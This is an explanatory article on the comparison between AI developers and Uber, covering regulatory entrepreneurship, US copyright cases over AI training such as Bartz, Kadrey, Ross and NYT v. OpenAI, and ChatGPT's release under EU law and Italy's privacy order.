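# AI companies and the Uber comparison: copying data and releasing products before the law is settled

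## What Uber and Airbnb did, and how the comparison reached AI

AI companies train their models on vast amounts of text, images, sound and video, much of it copyrighted and copied without permission, and they have released products such as the chatbot ChatGPT before legislators had written rules for them. Critics compare this to the early conduct of Uber, the ride-hailing company, and Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes to travellers. Both entered businesses of doubtful legality, grew fast, and sought legal approval once they had become hard to stop. The clearest example is Uber's fight with the city of New York in the summer of 2015.

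### Uber against New York

Uber had grown in four years from under 100 cars in New York to 25,000, nearly twice the number of yellow taxis, Lemire (2015) reported for the Associated Press in *NYC strikes Uber deal*. Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration said the growth was clogging the streets, and the City Council prepared to vote on a bill that would slow it while officials studied traffic for a year. The bill would have left existing cars on the road but allowed a dispatch base with more than 500 vehicles to add only 1 percent to its fleet during the study, according to Lorenzetti (2015) in *Uber faces off with New York mayor*, an article for *Fortune*. Uber had ten such bases and said they were growing by about 3 percent a month, so the bill would have let them add about as many cars in a year as they were then adding every ten days.

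Uber took the dispute to its customers. WNYC's *To Fight City Hall, Uber Plays to Race* (2015) put its New York membership at 2 million, with 25,000 more joining each week. Uber offered free rides to anyone willing to attend a protest at City Hall. On 16 July it added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which purported to show how long a customer would wait for a car if the bill passed. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2016), by the law professors Barry and Pollman, reports that the wait shown was always about twenty-five minutes, and that the app then led the customer to a petition against the mayor's plan. City Hall received over 20,000 emails in five days. Uber's television advertisements showed drivers who had struggled to find work or pay a mortgage before Uber, and accused the mayor of putting his donors in the taxi industry ahead of jobs.

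On 22 July, the night before the vote, the city backed down. Shorris (2015), in *Statement from First Deputy Mayor Anthony Shorris*, announced that the council would shelve the cap during a traffic study due to end in November, and that Uber would share more data and keep to "its approximate current rate of growth". City officials told Lemire that this resembled what they had offered early in the negotiations, but the bill had been meant to curb that rate of growth. It is hard to say how much the emails contributed to the retreat. Council staff maintained that the bill would have passed, while Governor Andrew Cuomo and a growing number of other officials had called for a delay, and the mayor's position seemed to weaken as the advertising ran. The city imposed a cap in 2018, so Uber gained a three-year delay.

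In New York in 2015, Uber worked through licensed bases, and the council was proposing a new restriction on a business it already tolerated. The case shows what size and a mobilized public can do, but the examples of Uber breaking the law come from other cities.

### Regulatory entrepreneurship

Barry and Pollman named the general pattern "regulatory entrepreneurship", which their draft defined as entering a line of business "in which changing the law is a significant part ...". The final version, *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017), replaced "entering" with "pursuing". This small revision matters for AI because a company can pursue a business for years before it decides that the law has to change. The draft treated Federal Express as a borderline case for this reason. The company began in 1971 with no plan to change the law, found that it could not work around the rules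 on air cargo, started lobbying hard in 1976 and got the deregulation it wanted a year later.

Regulatory entrepreneurship describes a line of business rather than a whole company. Google's search engine needed no change in the law, but its self-driving cars could not succeed commercially until states allowed them on their roads, so Google was a regulatory entrepreneur only in cars. Barry and Pollman acknowledge that the category is a matter of degree, since there is no sharp point at which legal change becomes important enough to a business plan to count. The legal change can also be informal. If the responsible agency credibly commits to not enforcing a law, the company gets what it wanted, just as it would if legislators repealed the law.

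Ordinary lobbying is different because it mostly defends a business that is already legal and profitable. American carmakers lobbied for decades against fuel-efficiency standards, but their business plans never depended on making cars legal. Banks that lobbied against limits on where they could open branches were a closer case, though they too were expanding a business that was already legal. Tesla, by contrast, decided from the beginning to sell its cars directly to customers, which many states prohibited.

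A company engages in regulatory arbitrage when it changes the form of a transaction, but not its substance, to come under a more favorable rule. The arbitrageur accepts the existing rules and chooses among them, while the regulatory entrepreneur takes on a serious legal risk and tries to remove it.

### Three tactics

Barry and Pollman found that when a young company tries to change a law that an entrenched industry wants to keep, it hires lobbyists and former officials, as companies always have, and also uses three less familiar tactics.

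It starts by acting in a legal grey area or breaking the law. New technology helps, because a company can argue that the people who wrote an old rule cannot have had its business in mind. Barry and Pollman note that outsiders can seldom tell whether a company is knowingly violating the law. They claim only that such companies read the law very favourably and that the correctness of the reading "is not a first-order concern". Uber reportedly ignored a cease-and-desist demand from regulators in San Francisco, its first city. In Paris, it kept running one of its services after a new law made it illegal, and paid its drivers' fines. The reasoning, according to Yishan Wong, an investor and former chief executive of Reddit, is that if the business does nothing morally egregious, its officers risk little personally beyond the failure of the company, and the authorities usually end up tolerating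 a business that many people like.

The company then grows as fast as it can to become too big to ban. This political use of growth can justify prices that would otherwise look foolishly low. Uber cut fares by a quarter in San Francisco and Los Angeles and paid its drivers the difference. Wong describes Airbnb as being in the same race. Hotels need time to react, and legislators need more time to debate, amend and enforce laws. By then, a company "moving at internet speed" may have millions of satisfied customers.

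Finally, it mobilizes those customers. After Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its users there the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds wrote to him. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. Airbnb did this on a larger scale. Many cities reserved short-term letting for hotels and similar businesses. Airbnb had already won a change in the law in San Francisco, its home city, but opponents put Proposition F, a measure to tighten the limits again, on the November 2015 ballot. Airbnb spent $8.4 million campaigning against it. More than 2,000 volunteers knocked on about 285,000 doors, and advertisements showed hosts who let rooms to pay for childcare or to support elderly parents. Voters rejected the measure by ten points.

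Barry and Pollman's account allows that such companies can do good as well as harm. Some laws give a small group a large benefit and spread the cost thinly over everyone else, who then have little reason to organize. Taxi licensing is the obvious candidate. A company that profits from repeal and can reach millions of people through an app may get such a law repealed when nobody else would try. But it will use the same power against a good law, because it is after profit in either case. People arguing about AI mostly use "Uber" as a term of abuse, and the theory behind the comparison does not settle whether they should.

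### When it works

The tactics do not suit every business. The company has to be able to add users quickly and at little cost, as a software firm can and an advertising agency cannot. It has to be able to reach those users, preferably often, and to know where they live, because legislators listen to their own constituents. It also helps if the product appeals to a wide range of people. Barry and Pollman cite research finding that American policy is more likely to change when people with high incomes favour the change, but a campaign also needs people the public will sympathise with. Uber had both the professional going home on a rainy night and the driver who needed the work.

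Whether a company can defy a law and get it changed depends as much on the law as on the business. A company can treat a modest fine as a business expense, but not prison for its executives. Barry and Pollman observe that payment companies have been noticeably more timid in states where transferring money without a licence is a felony. Local and state laws make better targets than national ones because they change faster, campaigns against them cost less, and a company can choose where to begin and survive losing in some places. When Portland resisted, Uber opened across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in the suburbs, until people in the city felt surrounded. A company could not put the same pressure on the United States by opening in Canada.

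It also helps companies if politicians rather than judges decide. Twenty thousand emails may sway a city council but are unlikely to sway a federal judge with life tenure. Many of the best-known failures in Barry and Pollman's account are companies that ended up fighting national copyright law in federal court, such as Napster and Aereo, which both went into bankruptcy after losing. The video recorder is an important exception. When film studios sued over it in the years around 1980, its makers could not be sure that home taping was legal, but in 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for them without any change to the statute. AI developers would say that this precedent fits them, but AI training also appears to fall under federal copyright law, where a product's popularity counts for less than it did at New York's City Hall.

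### Who compares AI companies to Uber

Oreskovic (2024) made the plainest version of the comparison in *Can we afford to let AI companies ask for forgiveness*, a *Fortune* column published that May. He wrote that "asking for forgiveness, rather than permission, is Silicon Valley's favorite business model", gave Uber's unapproved entry into cities as his first example, and said that the AI boom was starting the cycle again. Two of his AI examples are about haste more than law. Google had switched on AI answers in its search engine for all American users, with no way to opt out, and the feature had told people to put glue on pizza. A former OpenAI director had said that the company's board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. His example of OpenAI's paid agreements to train on the work of publishers such as News Corp and *The Atlantic* is closer to the Uber case. OpenAI was signing these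 while the *New York Times* was suing it for taking such material without payment, and Oreskovic asked whether it would have signed any of them if nobody had challenged it.

Two months earlier, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly had compared AI companies to Uber to make a different complaint. *AI Has an Uber Problem* (O'Reilly, 2024) argues that investors' billions let Uber and Lyft sell rides below cost and drive out rivals before passengers had really chosen between them, and that prices rose steeply once the two had the market to themselves. O'Reilly fears that the AI market will also become concentrated too early. He cites reports that OpenAI trained on copyrighted material from pirate sites as an example of the bad behaviour that a race for capital produces, and he worries that settlements with copyright owners will price out smaller competitors. He does not accuse the companies of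 changing the law, and neither does the economist Brad DeLong, whose *Rashomon-AI* compares OpenAI with Uber to ask how long investors will keep funding losses.

The Uber comparison therefore covers at least two accusations, and neither quite matches Barry and Pollman's. Saying that a company asked for forgiveness instead of permission means only that it acted first. Anyone who relies on an untested reading of the law does that, including those whom the courts later vindicate. Regulatory entrepreneurship also requires that the company's plan depended on getting the law or its enforcement to change. Oreskovic mentions Uber explicitly, but his accusation is the weaker one, of acting first.

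Legal scholars appear to have rarely applied the theory explicitly to AI. Pollman herself, in The Regulatory Review's *On Startups and Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2023), named Uber, Airbnb and Tesla as recent examples and mentioned AI only as a new technology that raises "a host of legal issues". She did not list OpenAI, although ChatGPT had been released a year earlier.

*AI and Doctrinal Collapse* (Solow-Niederman, 2026) is the closest scholarly work to the Uber comparison, but it describes a different practice. Privacy law and copyright law both govern data, on different principles, and the paper argues that the boundary between them has blurred so much that a well-advised company can move between the two as it suits. On Solow-Niederman's account, OpenAI has argued that its training data was public, so neither body of law restricted its use, and has also refused to disclose the data,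 claiming that it is confidential. This criticism is serious, and in one respect harsher than the Uber comparison, because a company that can profit from confusion in existing law does not need to campaign for a new law.

### The copyright law in dispute

AI developers answer the whole comparison by denying its premise: they needed no permission, because training was lawful from the start. In the United States that answer rests on fair use, the rule in section 107 of the Copyright Act that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Judges apply it case by case and weigh four factors together:

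1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and, in the case law, whether it is "transformative", meaning that it puts the work to a new purpose or gives it a new character;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work, with imaginative writing getting more protection than factual writing;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

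Opinions differ on whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work without permission. Knowing Machines' *Can GenAI companies train their systems on images, text, code*, a guide for people whose work developers may have used, gives the short answer "probably yes". Stout (2026) is more cautious, writing that licensing may be impractical because developers need so many works and each adds so little, but that fair use is an affirmative defence, so a company that pleads it has already technically infringed. That puts the point too strongly. A defendant does have to raise fair use and prove it, but section 107 says that a fair use "is not an infringement of copyright", so a developer who wins on fair use never infringed by copying the work. If the developer loses, the copying was unlawful from the start, which makes its legal status hard to characterize before a court rules. Copyright owners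 have brought more than 70 suits seeking such rulings, by the count in Harvard Magazine's *Is Copyright Law the Wrong Weapon Against AI?*.

The amount an AI company would owe if it lost a copyright case depends largely on statutory damages. A copyright owner who cannot prove a financial loss, or prefers not to try, may instead ask the court to set a sum between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, regardless of how many copies were made. The maximum rises to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, where the defendant knew that the copying was unlawful or recklessly disregarded the risk. For 100,000 books, the minimum would ordinarily be $75 million and the wilful maximum $15 billion, far more than the small fines Uber dealt with in Paris. Statutory damages are available only if the owner registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began, or within three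 months of first publishing it. Otherwise, the owner can recover only actual losses and the infringer's profits from the work. Commercial publishers commonly register their books, but hardly anyone registers a blog post or forum comment, so most of what developers scrape from the web probably doesn't qualify for statutory damages.

The other remedy is an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. The Copyright Act lets a judge forbid further infringement and order the destruction of infringing copies, which might in principle include a set of training data or even, on some theories, a model. A copyright owner who wins the case does not automatically get an injunction. Since the Supreme Court decided *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test courts also apply to copyright, the owner must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury that money cannot make good,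 that the balance of hardships favours an order, and that an order would not harm the public interest. A defendant with hundreds of millions of users can contest the last two points on grounds other than copyright.

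## Training on copyrighted work before courts had ruled

When critics apply the Uber comparison to training data, they rely on three premises:

1. The law was unsettled when the copying began.
2. Developers knew this and went ahead.
3. Their business depended on the law changing, or on courts reading it their way.

There is good evidence that the law was unsettled and that developers knew this. It is harder to show that they needed the law to change, because they say it already allowed their training on copyrighted work.

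### What developers knew

The closest precedent was *Authors Guild v. Google*. Google had scanned more than 20 million books, many without permission, so that people could search the full text and see short snippets. In 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that this was fair use, because searching books served a different purpose from reading them and the snippets were a poor substitute for the books. But the judges said the dispute "tests the boundaries of fair use". Google's tool also pointed people towards books, whereas a model that answers questions in its own words may give them less reason to open the original. No American court had ruled on copying to train such a model when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

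About three years earlier, OpenAI had called the law uncertain. When the US Patent and Trademark Office asked for comments on AI and intellectual property in 2019, OpenAI replied that training was fair use under current law. It added that legal uncertainty imposed substantial costs on developers and "should be authoritatively resolved". The two positions are consistent, because a company can expect to win in court while knowing that no court has ruled. The comment shows that OpenAI knew it was relying on an untested reading of the law.

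Evidence of how developers gathered data is more damaging. In April 2024 Metz and colleagues reported in the *New York Times* (*How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for A.I.*) that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos, although some employees had discussed whether this broke YouTube's rules. Google, which owns YouTube, had also transcribed videos, and said its agreements with their creators allowed this. The newspaper was already suing OpenAI at the time. The evidence about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is harder to discount because it comes from court records. A federal judge found that the company had downloaded millions of pirated books that it could have bought, to avoid what its chief executive called a "legal/practice/business slog". According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, news publishers now suing OpenAI say that it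 also obtained a set of more than 1.8 million *Times* articles under a licence limited to non-commercial research.

How much the developers' knowledge counts against them depends on what they copied. They had a respectable argument for copying open web pages but a much weaker one for taking books from pirate sites, because no theory about how models learn explains why they could not have bought the books.

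Privacy law was also unsettled. Solow-Niederman describes two tactics that companies can use because the boundary between copyright and privacy law is blurred. A company can "buy" data from another business in a deal that ignores the privacy of the people the data describes, or it can "ask" its own users for broad consent in its terms of service. Google's 2023 change to its terms fits the second tactic. Metz and colleagues reported that Google widened the terms so that it could use more public material, such as publicly shared documents, for its AI products. Both tactics favour established companies, because they have the money to buy data and existing users who can give consent.

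Solow-Niederman traces the problem to long-standing choices about how to divide the law of data, and sees companies' opportunism as a result of those choices. OpenAI asked for an authoritative answer in 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers profit from confusion, at least for copyright.

### Whether the law had to change

Developers have a strong reply to the claim that they needed the law to change. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in its court dispute with the *Times*, relies on Google Books and on older cases in which courts let companies copy whole programs to study how they worked. On this view, copying an entire work can be lawful if the copier uses it to extract something that copyright does not protect. Training extracts patterns of language and facts about the world, and "nobody owns facts". If that is right, OpenAI's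 training was lawful under existing law.

Barry and Pollman's definition of regulatory entrepreneurship requires that changing the law be a significant part of the business plan, as it was for Tesla. No American statute mentions AI training, and a company that expects to win under existing law is planning to defend a lawsuit rather than change the law.

But the developers did depend on courts reading the law in their favour. OpenAI told a committee of the British House of Lords, in evidence that became public in January 2024, that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It also maintained that copyright law did not forbid training. A company that believes both needs either the courts to agree with it or licences from an enormous number of owners. Depending on a favourable ruling amounts to regulatory entrepreneurship only if a court's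 first ruling on a question counts as a change in the law, and Barry and Pollman's examples mostly involve more than that. Google took the same risk when it began scanning books in 2004, and it won after ten years in court.

### Two judges in San Francisco

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other that training generative AI on copyrighted work was fair use in the cases before them. They disagreed on almost every other important issue.

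In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over a permanent digital library that Anthropic had assembled. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, and later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. Judge William Alsup considered each use separately. He called training "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes" and held it fair, noting that the plaintiffs did not claim that Claude reproduced their books for users. They did argue that training would lead to a flood of competing works, but he answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well also produces competitors, and that copyright does not protect authors from such competition. He allowed the scanning because it only replaced paper copies that Anthropic owned with digital ones. But he held that keeping pirated books in a general library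 was not fair use, and that intending to train on some of them did not excuse it.

That left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated books, and Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of a large class of copyright owners. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of about 482,000 works. The settlement covered far fewer than seven million works because the downloads included many duplicates and the class was limited to books with timely copyright registrations. Statutory damages for the same works could ordinarily have ranged from about $362 million to about $72 billion if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic paid for how it acquired the books. Alsup had already held that training on them was lawful, although people sometimes cite the settlement as the price of training.

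In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Facebook's parent company over the use of their books to train its Llama models. Meta, too, had taken books from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, but thought that in most cases it would still be illegal without permission because of market dilution. A model trained on novels can produce any number of new ones, which can reduce human authors' sales without copying a sentence. Chhabria thought Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren was poor, because teaching children to write doesn't enable one person to produce competing works in such numbers.

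Meta won anyway. The plaintiffs had argued that Llama could reproduce their text, but it would reproduce no more than about fifty words of any of their books. They had also argued that they lost licence fees, which Chhabria rejected as circular, since an owner is entitled to a fee for training only if training is not fair use. The plaintiffs offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. Chhabria wrote that his ruling did not establish that Meta's training was lawful, only that these authors had "made the wrong arguments". University of Utah law professor Contreras (2026) summarizes the holding as "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's win to poor lawyering by the plaintiffs. Chhabria also treated the downloading as part of the training it served, whereas Alsup had judged it separately. If Chhabria is right to treat them together, a developer with a good fair use defence faces less legal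 risk from having used pirate sites.

The two decisions conflict most directly on market dilution. Chhabria's reading fits the wording of the fourth fair use factor, which concerns the market for the work. But copyright ordinarily lets people compete with an author as long as they do not copy protected expression, and a rule against dilution would partly protect authors from competition itself. Chhabria replied that earlier courts had little reason to consider the problem because no earlier copying had made competition possible on such a scale. No appeals court has settled the question. Anthropic's settlement ended *Bartz*, and in July 2026 Contreras listed no interlocutory appeal in *Kadrey*, where a trial on other issues was still to come.

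### The first appeal

The first American court to decide whether AI training was fair use ruled against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up now defunct, had built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each judicial opinion. Ross's contractor used thousands of these headnotes to write questions for about 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a question with passages from opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge hearing the case in district court, at first left fair use to a jury. In February 2025 he changed his mind, rejected Ross's fair use defense and held that the company had infringed 2,243 headnotes.

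The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, affirmed his decision on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright protection, and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose, to build a direct competitor. Ross advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms switched to Ross.

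Ross's search engine showed users only passages from judicial opinions, which anyone may copy, and never the headnotes. The ruling therefore weakens the argument that training must be fair if the output contains none of the protected text. Its reach is uncertain, though. Ross's system wrote nothing new, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the judges stressed this was not a generative AI case. A general-purpose chatbot also has many uses besides competing with any one publisher. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for an alliance of copyright owners, treats the ruling as a bad sign for those defendants, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use. Authors Alliance also thinks the court misapplied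 merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways.

Courts in Europe have reached different results under different statutes. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed the rights in nine German songs, because its models had memorized the lyrics and would reproduce them in response to simple prompts. In *Getty v. Stability AI*, decided the same month, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs it was trained on. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

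### New York Times v. OpenAI

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and its main partner, Microsoft, in December 2023, after months of negotiation. The newspaper's *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), the current version of its claim, accuses the companies of copying millions of *Times* articles, giving them "particular emphasis" in training, and using them to build "substitutive products". An exhibit to the original complaint collected a hundred examples in which GPT-4, given part of a *Times* article, reproduced long passages of the rest almost word for word.

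OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the *Times* had needed tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts containing excerpts from the articles, according to BTW Media. OpenAI was still asking for the prompts in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The objection is relevant to how often ordinary users receive copied articles, but less so to whether the model had memorized them, since a prompt containing an article's opening does not supply the paragraphs that follow.

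Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some claims in April 2025 but kept the main ones, including the claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to infringement by their users. The publishers then sought ChatGPT's conversation logs to look for copied articles, and OpenAI resisted, citing its users' privacy. OpenAI lost and handed over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Solow-Niederman uses this dispute to illustrate her argument, because a company can cite privacy to withhold logs even while its own scraping intrudes on other people's privacy.

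OpenAI then used those conversations in its defence. On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers, by then including the owners of the *Chicago Tribune*, *Mother Jones* and CNET, asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the facts are not in dispute. OpenAI says its expert found only 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' text in the 20 million conversations, or about 1,200 per billion conversations. The publishers' experts ran more than 250 million prompts designed to extract articles. By OpenAI's account, they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works, and on average under 4.4 percent of the text of each. OpenAI compares this with the 16 percent that the authors' experts extracted in the Google Books case, which Google won. These figures are good evidence that ChatGPT rarely reproduces articles, but they are not evidence against the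 complaint that it can replace an article by paraphrasing it.

OpenAI responds that the paraphrases take only facts. It also denies harming the publishers' business. The *Times* has more subscribers than ever, and an economist hired by OpenAI compared individual users before and after they started using ChatGPT and found no effect on visits to the publishers' sites.

The publishers argue that the defendants copied their work at five stages, from acquiring it to producing answers. They have identified 10.8 million works, though OpenAI says the publishers' own experts trace only 6.3 million to training. The publishers borrow Chhabria's theory of market dilution and, unlike the authors in *Kadrey*, offer evidence for it. According to PPC Land, they calculate that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices. According to Axios' *Historic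 NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), they also argue that the San Francisco decisions differ from their case because the authors in those cases had not shown that the models' output competed with their work.

Some of the publishers' best evidence comes from inside the companies. Newly unsealed filings, reported by Davies and Guaglione (2026) in *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense*, show that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products "are largely substitutive, period" and an "existential threat" to publishers. Microsoft recorded that users of its Copilot chatbot clicked through to the *Times* and *Daily News* sites 83 to 93 percent less often than users of its search engine. The publishers' lawyers chose these extracts, and the lower click rate does not show how many Copilot users would otherwise have visited the sites. Still, Turley's remark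 is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that its products do not harm the publishers' market.

A separate part of the case concerns Browse, the ChatGPT feature that fetches web pages to answer a question. OpenAI announced in March 2023 how site owners could block it. *Times* employees discussed the announcement within days, but the paper did not fully block the feature until April 2024. OpenAI argues that publishers who had not yet blocked it had given an implied licence. This treats silence as consent, so it fits the critics' complaint that AI companies seek forgiveness rather than permission more closely than anything in the argument about training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also distinguishes Browse from training. It asked to file a brief supporting neither side, arguing that training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers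 probably was not, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

The twenty outside briefs that OpenAI has publicized all support fair use. They come from library associations, law professors and technology groups, among others, and one is from the US government. Each side has also attacked the other's conduct. In July the publishers accused OpenAI of misleading the court for two years about whether it could search its data for their articles, and asked for penalties. That dispute has delayed their request for judgment on ChatGPT's output. In October the publishers withdrew a study after OpenAI pointed out that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this.

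Stein has yet to rule on fair use. The motions were still pending in early November, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a running list of filings and orders, showed no decision in late November. If he leaves any of the main questions to a jury, the trial would probably be in 2027. He is bound by Google Books but not by the Third Circuit's ruling, and he will have to decide whether a chatbot that answers readers' questions is more like Google's search tool or Ross.

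## Releasing products before there were rules for them

The other half of the Uber comparison concerns products that companies released before any law dealt with them specifically. Critics accuse companies of asking for forgiveness rather than permission in three different situations: when no rule exists, when people reasonably disagree about whether a rule applies, and when a company breaks a rule that clearly applies. Where no rule exists, there is nobody to ask for permission, so critics can only argue that the release was reckless or that a rule should have existed.

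Taxi licensing rules were in force when Uber arrived. Uber argued that they did not cover it because it was a technology company connecting drivers with passengers, not a taxi firm. This left the legality of some of its early conduct in dispute until courts and legislators addressed the argument. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that Uber's service with non-professional drivers was a transport service. Uber's defiance of the new law in Paris, however, was a clear breach.

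Companies need approval to sell a medicine or an airliner, but no law required it for a chatbot in 2022. General laws still applied, however. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio (2023) pointed out that Europe's data protection law already regulated AI.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", saying it wanted feedback from a wide range of users. A million people signed up within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. OpenAI began selling a subscription on 1 February 2023.

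OpenAI told Italy's data protection authority that it had neither planned nor foreseen a major consumer service, and its general counsel, Che Chang, said much the same in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025). OpenAI had a reason to tell the regulator this, since it was trying to avoid a fine. But Helen Toner, a former director, said that the board learned of the launch from Twitter, and this gives the claim some support, because a company expecting a hit would probably have told its board. According to Oreskovic, Toner gave the launch as one reason the board lost trust in Sam Altman, the chief executive, whom it briefly dismissed in 2023. Her complaint is about how OpenAI governed itself, and it does not show that the release broke any law.

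OpenAI also has a general argument for releasing products early. Altman wrote in February 2023 that gradual releases give the public and policymakers time to understand the technology, adapt to it and write rules. OpenAI added that April that laboratory testing cannot predict every way people will use or abuse a system, so the company has to learn from real use. The argument has some merit, because legislators would have found it hard to write good rules for a chatbot that few people had tried. But OpenAI alone decided what counted as gradual, and the people exposed to the mistakes had no say. ChatGPT also reached 100 million users in two months, which left little time for anyone to adapt.

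ChatGPT's release had a considerable effect on European law. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and most of the obligations in it depended on what a system was for. Software for screening job applicants would be high-risk, for example, while a spam filter would not. A chatbot that can write poems, computer code and job references has no single purpose, so it fitted this scheme badly. Governments had noticed the problem before ChatGPT. The position they adopted on 6 December 2022 already mentioned general-purpose AI but left much of the detail for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed specific duties for the developers of the underlying models. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models and preferred codes of conduct.

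The final Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties began to apply in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and developers got two more years to comply for models already on the market.

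ChatGPT's release belongs in the first category, because no rule required product approval, and it only loosely resembles Uber's conduct. Uber wanted cities to lift restrictions, whereas ChatGPT's success led the EU to add obligations that were not in its first draft of the AI Act. The closest parallel to Uber is the extra time the EU gave existing models to comply, which favoured companies that had released their products first.

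### Italy's order against ChatGPT

European regulators could act under data protection law without waiting for the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers any handling of personal data, including data publicly available online. An organization needs one of six legal bases to handle personal data, such as the person's consent, a contract, or a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not override.

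On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy while it investigated. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) reports that the Garante found OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no proper legal basis for using the data to train its models. The Garante also found that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that nothing kept out children under 13, although OpenAI's terms excluded them.

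Italy's data protection authority said there appeared to be "no legal basis underpinning the massive collection and processing of personal data" to train ChatGPT, the Law Society of Ireland's *Italian watchdog puts short-term block on ChatGPT* (2023) reported. OpenAI later told the authority that more than 99 percent of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the investigation, ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, but the training potentially affected every Italian with any public information on the web.

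OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and offered to cooperate. On 11 April the authority set nine conditions, most of them due by the end of the month, and the service returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published an explanation of how it used personal data in training, and it now asked users to confirm their age. According to *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (Chan, 2023), it also gave people across the EU a form for objecting to the use of their data. The authority had asked for a way to correct false statements about people, but allowed deletion where correction was technically impossible. The authority also told OpenAI to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and to rely on either consent or legitimate interest. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, so people who wanted their data kept out of training had to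 object.

None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to withdraw or retrain the models it had already built from scraped data, so OpenAI benefited from having finished the collection before any regulator looked at it. Still, the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the order with quick and concrete changes to a product that many millions of people used.

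In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced that December, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6 percent of its 2023 revenue. Of this, €9 million was for lacking a documented legal basis, failing to inform people and failing to check ages. Another €5.68 million was for mishandling the ninth condition, which required OpenAI to run a public information campaign and agree its content with the authority first. OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview and advertisements without that agreement. The remaining €320,000 was for reporting the March data breach to the Irish regulator but not the Italian one.

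OpenAI's main defence on the legal basis was that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and started using it as a service. The authority replied that offering a service depends on what the company does, and that OpenAI had put a free, easy-to-use product online for the whole world. OpenAI's lawyers had started documenting a legal basis on 11 January 2023, six weeks after the launch, and finished a first draft on 24 February. The authority held that OpenAI had to show it had identified a legal basis before launch, and that it could not.

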